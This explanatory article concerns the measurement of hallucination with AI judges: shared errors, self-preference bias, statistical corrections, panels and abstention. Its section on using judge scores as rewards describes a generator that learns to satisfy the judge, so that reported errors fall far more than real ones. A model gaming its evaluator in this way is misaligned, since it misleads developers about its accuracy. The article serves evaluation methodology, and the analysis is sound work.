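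*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives 11 examples in which three separately trained vision-language models reached the same wrong answer with high confidence and hardly responded to changes in the image. Because the examples are few and the selection required all three models to fail, they don't show how common the problem is.

### Do different models rarely invent the same thing?

*CrossCheckGPT* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2024) bases its hallucination score on the assumption that independent models are unlikely to hallucinate the same content. In the explicit version, several "evidence models" each describe the image several times, and a language model checks whether each description supports each sentence of the text. If 7 of 20 descriptions fail to support a sentence, its score is 0.35, before any weighting of the evidence models. In the implicit version, the evidence models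 check the sentence itself for errors.

The implicit version's ranking of nine vision-language models had a 98% correlation with the ranking from human annotation. With no ties, that means the two rankings differed only by one swapped pair of neighbours. But the implicit version is in effect a panel of judges, and the explicit version, which relies much more directly on the assumption, reached only 75%. On individual images, the best correlation with human labels was 53%, so the method is much less useful for auditing a single caption than for building a benchmark.

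Results from text-only models had already given reason to doubt the assumption. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), 13 models from four families answered questions that models had written about made-up concepts. 54% of the time, they chose the answer that the model that wrote the question had marked as correct.

Sun and colleagues also show what happens when the evidence models are related to the model that wrote the text. On biographies written by text-only models, evidence models based on Llama 2 made Vicuna look better, with a hallucination score of 42.9 against 45.7 for Mistral. Evidence models based on Mistral reversed the order, giving Vicuna 45.0 and Mistral 41.8. Using both families together removed the obvious bias but left Vicuna and Mistral almost tied, at 44.8 and 44.9.

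Developers can check whether a judge shares a generator's mistakes by taking claims that people have labelled false, asking the judge a neutral question about each ("How many apples are there?"), and counting how often its answer matches the false claim. If the judge repeats 30% of one generator's false claims and 10% of another's, its scores will probably favour the first generator.

### A preference for familiar text

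Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024) asked text-only models to compare their own text with other models' text. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 2026) object that a model may choose its own text because that text is better. They therefore had 12 vision-language models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and then score every model's captions.

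For each judge, they standardised its average scores for the 12 generators, which removes differences in leniency and in how widely the judge spreads its scores. Then they compared the judges' ratings of the same generator. If $a_{ij}$ is the standardised score that judge $j$ gives to generator $i$, the preference is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - \bar{a}_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the judges. Self-preference is the value for a model judging its own captions, $z_{ii}$.

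The self-preference score, measured in standard deviations, was positive for all 12 models, whether or not the judges also received human reference captions. Without references, it was 1.08 for GPT-4o and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is $\sqrt{11}$, about 3.3, so almost no other judge rated InternVL's captions as highly as InternVL did. These values don't show how many points a model gains by judging itself, because a small advantage can amount to three standard deviations if the other judges agree closely.

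Judges can still be biased when the generator is excluded from judging. Models built on Qwen tended to favour one another, and LLaVA-1.5 rated the captions of two successor models 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations above the average judge's rating. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, but it is hard to establish why because GPT-4o's training data is secret.

In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook pieces of wood for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the judges gave the caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it 1.000, compared with an average of 0.761 for its own captions. The wording may have raised the score, or Gemini may have mistaken the wood for beehives again. A developer could test this by having another model paraphrase the caption without changing its claims. If the score then falls, the wording was part of the reason.

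Koyama and colleagues compare each judge with the other judges rather than with human labels, so a judge that correctly accepted a detail the other eleven had missed would look biased. In SHEEP, Gemma 3's favourable ratings of its own responses were at least partly deserved. The judges in Koyama and colleagues' study also scored no human-written captions, so it is unclear how much a preference for familiar text lowers a human author's scores.

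*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce self-preference in text-only judges by changing the style of the responses and the data used in the later stages of training. A narrower task may also help. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge decided whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. Its net error was −0.041 on titles from a generator made by the judge's own vendor and −0.039 on titles from the other generators. The judge was choosing among catalogue entries, so a preference for a particular writing style could have little effect. A yes-or-no question about one claim in a caption is closer to this task than a rating of the whole caption.

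### Correct details that the judge cannot see

A strong generator may read "GALA" on a small sticker that a weaker judge can't make out. The judge may then flag the correct detail as a hallucination, and this will happen more often as generators get better at reading small print.

Kim and colleagues tested a simple form of judging by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

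An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A strong author gets 90 right, including all of those 70, and a weak author gets 50 right, all of them among the 70. Suppose that when the judge and an author are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, the larger of the two averages above. The judge then agrees with the strong author on 70 + 6 = 76 answers and with the weak author on 50 + 18 = 68, so scoring the authors by agreement with the judge shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 8.

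This is probably worse than what happens with captions, because a judge that is given a claim doesn't have to produce the answer. Once it has something to look for, it may be able to confirm "GALA", but it may also confirm "GOLD". To find out, people can take a random sample of a strong author's correct texts and count how many the judge flags.

### A ranking in the wrong order

The problems above affect a judge's sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of hallucinated texts it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of clean texts it passes. If these rates differ between authors, the judge can rank the authors in the wrong order.

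In this illustrative case, the judge scores 1,000 texts by each of two generators:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated texts | 300 | 200 |
| Caught by the judge | 180 (60%) | 170 (85%) |
| Clean texts | 700 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 (10%) | 120 (15%) |
| Reported hallucination rate | 25% | 29% |
| True hallucination rate | 30% | 20% |

A judge can rank generator A above generator B even though A hallucinates more. A's errors might be subtle, or ones the judge would also make, while B might use wording that the judge tends to flag. Scoring more texts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

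Threshold calibration can repair part of this. Suppose that raising the threshold for B alone reduces the false flags to 10% and the catch rate to 78%. The judge then reports 23.6% for B, which puts the two generators in the right order, but with a gap of 1.4 points instead of 10. Changing the threshold can't make A's errors as easy to detect as B's. Most thresholds carried over between authors in the SHEEP recalibration, but a developer can't assume that a threshold will transfer.

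### Correcting the reported rates

The usual correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. Let $h$ be the true hallucination rate, $r$ the reported rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The judge's flags consist of hallucinated texts that it catches and clean texts that it flags by mistake:

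$$r = s\,h + (1-c)(1-h).$$

Solving for $h$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$h = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

For generator A, the corrected rate is (0.25 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15/0.50 = 30%. For B, it is (0.29 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.14/0.70 = 20%. Both match the true rates, so the correction also puts the generators in the right order.

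The formula works only with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each author's own text. If a developer measures them on A's text and reuses them for B, the estimate for B becomes 0.19/0.50 = 38%, so B looks worse than before. No shared pair of values can fix the ranking if the judge does better than chance, because the formula then applies the same increasing linear function to both reported rates. This keeps their order and widens the gap between them by a factor of $1/(s+c-1)$.

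Lee and colleagues point out that the correction can remain valid when the test data changes. This requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the text is correct. The condition fails if the judge favors certain authors or has trouble with the kind of errors they make.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case, again with text. Two judges marked answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

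| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse, and its interval still excluded zero. Separate calibration avoided this false certainty, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ (explained below) got the direction right but overestimated the lead.

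The denominator $s + c - 1$, called Youden's $J$, explains most of this. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags hallucinated and clean texts equally often. Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also had a much lower $J$ on Gemma 3's answers (0.18) than on Qwen's (0.53). Its raw verdicts underrated Gemma 3 too, so a judge doesn't always favour a model from its own family.

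Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each author, along with the difference between authors and an interval for that difference. A small difference is not enough evidence that authors can share a calibration. A judge with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity has the same $J$ as one with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, but if an author hallucinates in 20% of texts, the first judge would flag 20% of that author's texts and the second would flag 50%.

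### What a small labelled set does to the result

Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires texts that people have labelled, and there are usually few of those. If people label 100 random texts by generator A, only about 30 will contain hallucinations. If the judge happens to catch 15 of those instead of 18, the estimated sensitivity is 50% and the corrected rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. For generator B, 4 extra false flags among 80 clean texts lower the corrected rate from 20% to 13.8%.

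Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{h}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-h)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + h^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts that only the judge has scored, $m_1$ is the number of labelled hallucinated texts, and $m_0$ is the number of labelled clean texts. Scoring a million more texts with the judge makes the first term nearly zero but doesn't change the other two.

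With 100 labelled texts per author and unlimited scoring by the judge, the approximate 95% margins are as follows:

| Method | Generator A | Generator B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 30 ± 14 | 20 ± 10 | 10 ± 18 |
| Human labels alone | 30 ± 9 | 20 ± 8 | 10 ± 12 |
| PPI++ | 30 ± 8 | 20 ± 6 | 10 ± 10 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer on average, but 100 human labels per generator aren't enough for it to establish which generator hallucinates less. It does worse here than ignoring the judge and estimating each generator's hallucination rate directly from the human labels, because it uses those labels only to measure the judge's accuracy.

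PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human rate and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky sample:

$$\hat{h} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{r}_{\text{all}} - \hat{r}_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Suppose people find hallucinations in 34 of A's 100 labelled texts, and the judge flags 28 of the same 100 but only 25% of A's texts overall. The labelled sample then seems to contain slightly more errors than A's texts do overall. The best weight $\lambda$ is about 0.56, so the estimate is 34 + 0.56 × (25 − 28) = 32.3%. When $J$ is low, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate uses almost only the human labels.

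In this example, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by 28% for A and 38% for B. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no such method can reduce the number of labels by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. A benchmark maker with a weak judge and strong generators therefore still needs people to do much of the labeling.

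Very small samples can also produce impossible results. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative whenever the reported rate is below the estimated rate of false flags. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from 3 labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with low sensitivity that reported no errors in a batch of conversations. A zero from such a judge leaves nothing to correct, and it does not show that the text is clean.

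*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its final interval by repeatedly drawing new values for the sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) and resampling the judged data. This is good practice, but it still assumes that each rate is constant throughout the data.

The people who labelled titles for the recommender study could see the judge's verdict on the form, which may have biased their labels towards it and made the judge look more accurate. Hiding both the verdict and the author's name from labellers is safer.

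### When the score becomes a reward

Developers also use judges' scores to train generators. The generator then learns to write text that gets good scores, which improves accuracy only where the judge can tell correct statements from incorrect ones.

Suppose that 10 of a generator's 100 captions name a wrong object and another 10 give a wrong number. The judge detects 90% of the wrong objects and 30% of the wrong numbers, so it flags 12 captions (ignoring false flags). Training the generator to reduce the number of flags then removes nine of the object errors and none of the number errors. The reported error rate falls by two thirds, from 12% to about 4%, while the true rate falls by less than half, from 20% to 11%.

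The judge's sensitivity has also fallen, from 60% to 35%, although the judge hasn't changed. A developer who corrects the new reported rate with the old sensitivity would estimate 6.5 wrong captions instead of 11. After a generator trains on a judge's scores, the judge needs to be recalibrated on its output, as it would be for a new generator.

False flags also do harm. If a judge penalises mentions of small print that it can't read, the generator may learn to leave them out. LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions covered somewhat less of the images after OSCAR training, although those rewards also used human labels. Training on other judges' scores could instead encourage confident detail whether or not the image supports it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) finds that vision-language judges give too much weight to how informative a response is, and cites earlier evidence that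 reward models generalise worse when they rely on patterns in the text alone.

How similar the judge is to the generator also matters. Goel and colleagues trained stronger text-only models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. The training used labels rather than rewards, but the result fits the idea that a judge can't correct mistakes it shares with the generator.

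To check for this, a developer can keep a second judge out of training and have people label new samples before and after training. If the training judge's scores improve far more than the human scores, the generator has adapted to the judge. Using the second judge to detect this costs less than human labeling, but it will miss any error that both judges miss.

### What a panel of judges repairs

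A panel should help if its members make different mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the majority of 100 human answers as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18,$$

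where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ the average correlation. With the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6 judges.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, below its best member's 84.2%. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

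However, Kohli identified the best judge using the same labels used to score the panel. Someone without labels wouldn't know which judge to pick, and the average judge was right only about 67.5% of the time on the first dataset. A panel therefore offers decent protection against choosing a bad judge. People also disagree about many of the test sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers.

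*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a similar estimate for ten open models, which were worth 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Combining judges into a panel reduces their preference for particular models' captions more than it improves their agreement with human ratings. Koyama and colleagues combined five vision-language judges into an ensemble called Pomms, with weights fitted to human ratings of captions. Its preference for GPT-4o's captions was 0.23, compared with 1.08 when GPT-4o was the judge, and its preference for InternVL2.5-8B's captions was 0.34, compared with 3.03 when InternVL2.5-8B was the judge. Some of this reduction comes from how preference is measured, since each judge is compared with the average of all judges and an ensemble is close to that average by design. Pomms agreed with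 human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone on one benchmark (56.4 against 56.1) and less well on another (59.0 against 61.5).

A mixed panel is a sensible way to stop one model family from favouring its own captions, but it doesn't remove errors that the families share. A majority vote still has its own sensitivity and specificity for each author, so the rates of generators A and B would need the same correction if a panel had scored them.

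### When the judge declines to answer

An evaluator can also accept only the verdicts that seem reliable and send the rest to people. Kohli describes Trust-or-Escalate, by Jung and colleagues (2025), which uses a single judge's confidence to decide which cases need a person. With a panel of judges, the evaluator can use their disagreement instead.

In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items. Those verdicts were 90.9% accurate, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote on all items. But accepting only unanimous verdicts would have left people to label the other 681 items, and 29 of the unanimous verdicts were still wrong. If the judges had erred independently, a unanimous mistake would have been extremely rare.

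Abstention works best on details that the judge reads with low confidence, such as the illegible sticker. It does little about shared high-confidence errors, like those in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*. An auditor can estimate how many of these errors slip through by having people label a random sample of the accepted verdicts, in addition to cases where the judge abstained.

Abstention can also distort a comparison between generators. Suppose the judge declines to score 30 of 100 texts by generator B, and these include 15 of its 20 hallucinated texts. Only 5 of the remaining 70 texts are hallucinated, so B's hallucination rate appears to be about 7% instead of 20%. A benchmark therefore has to include the human verdicts on the declined texts in each generator's rate, and report how often the judge declined for each generator.
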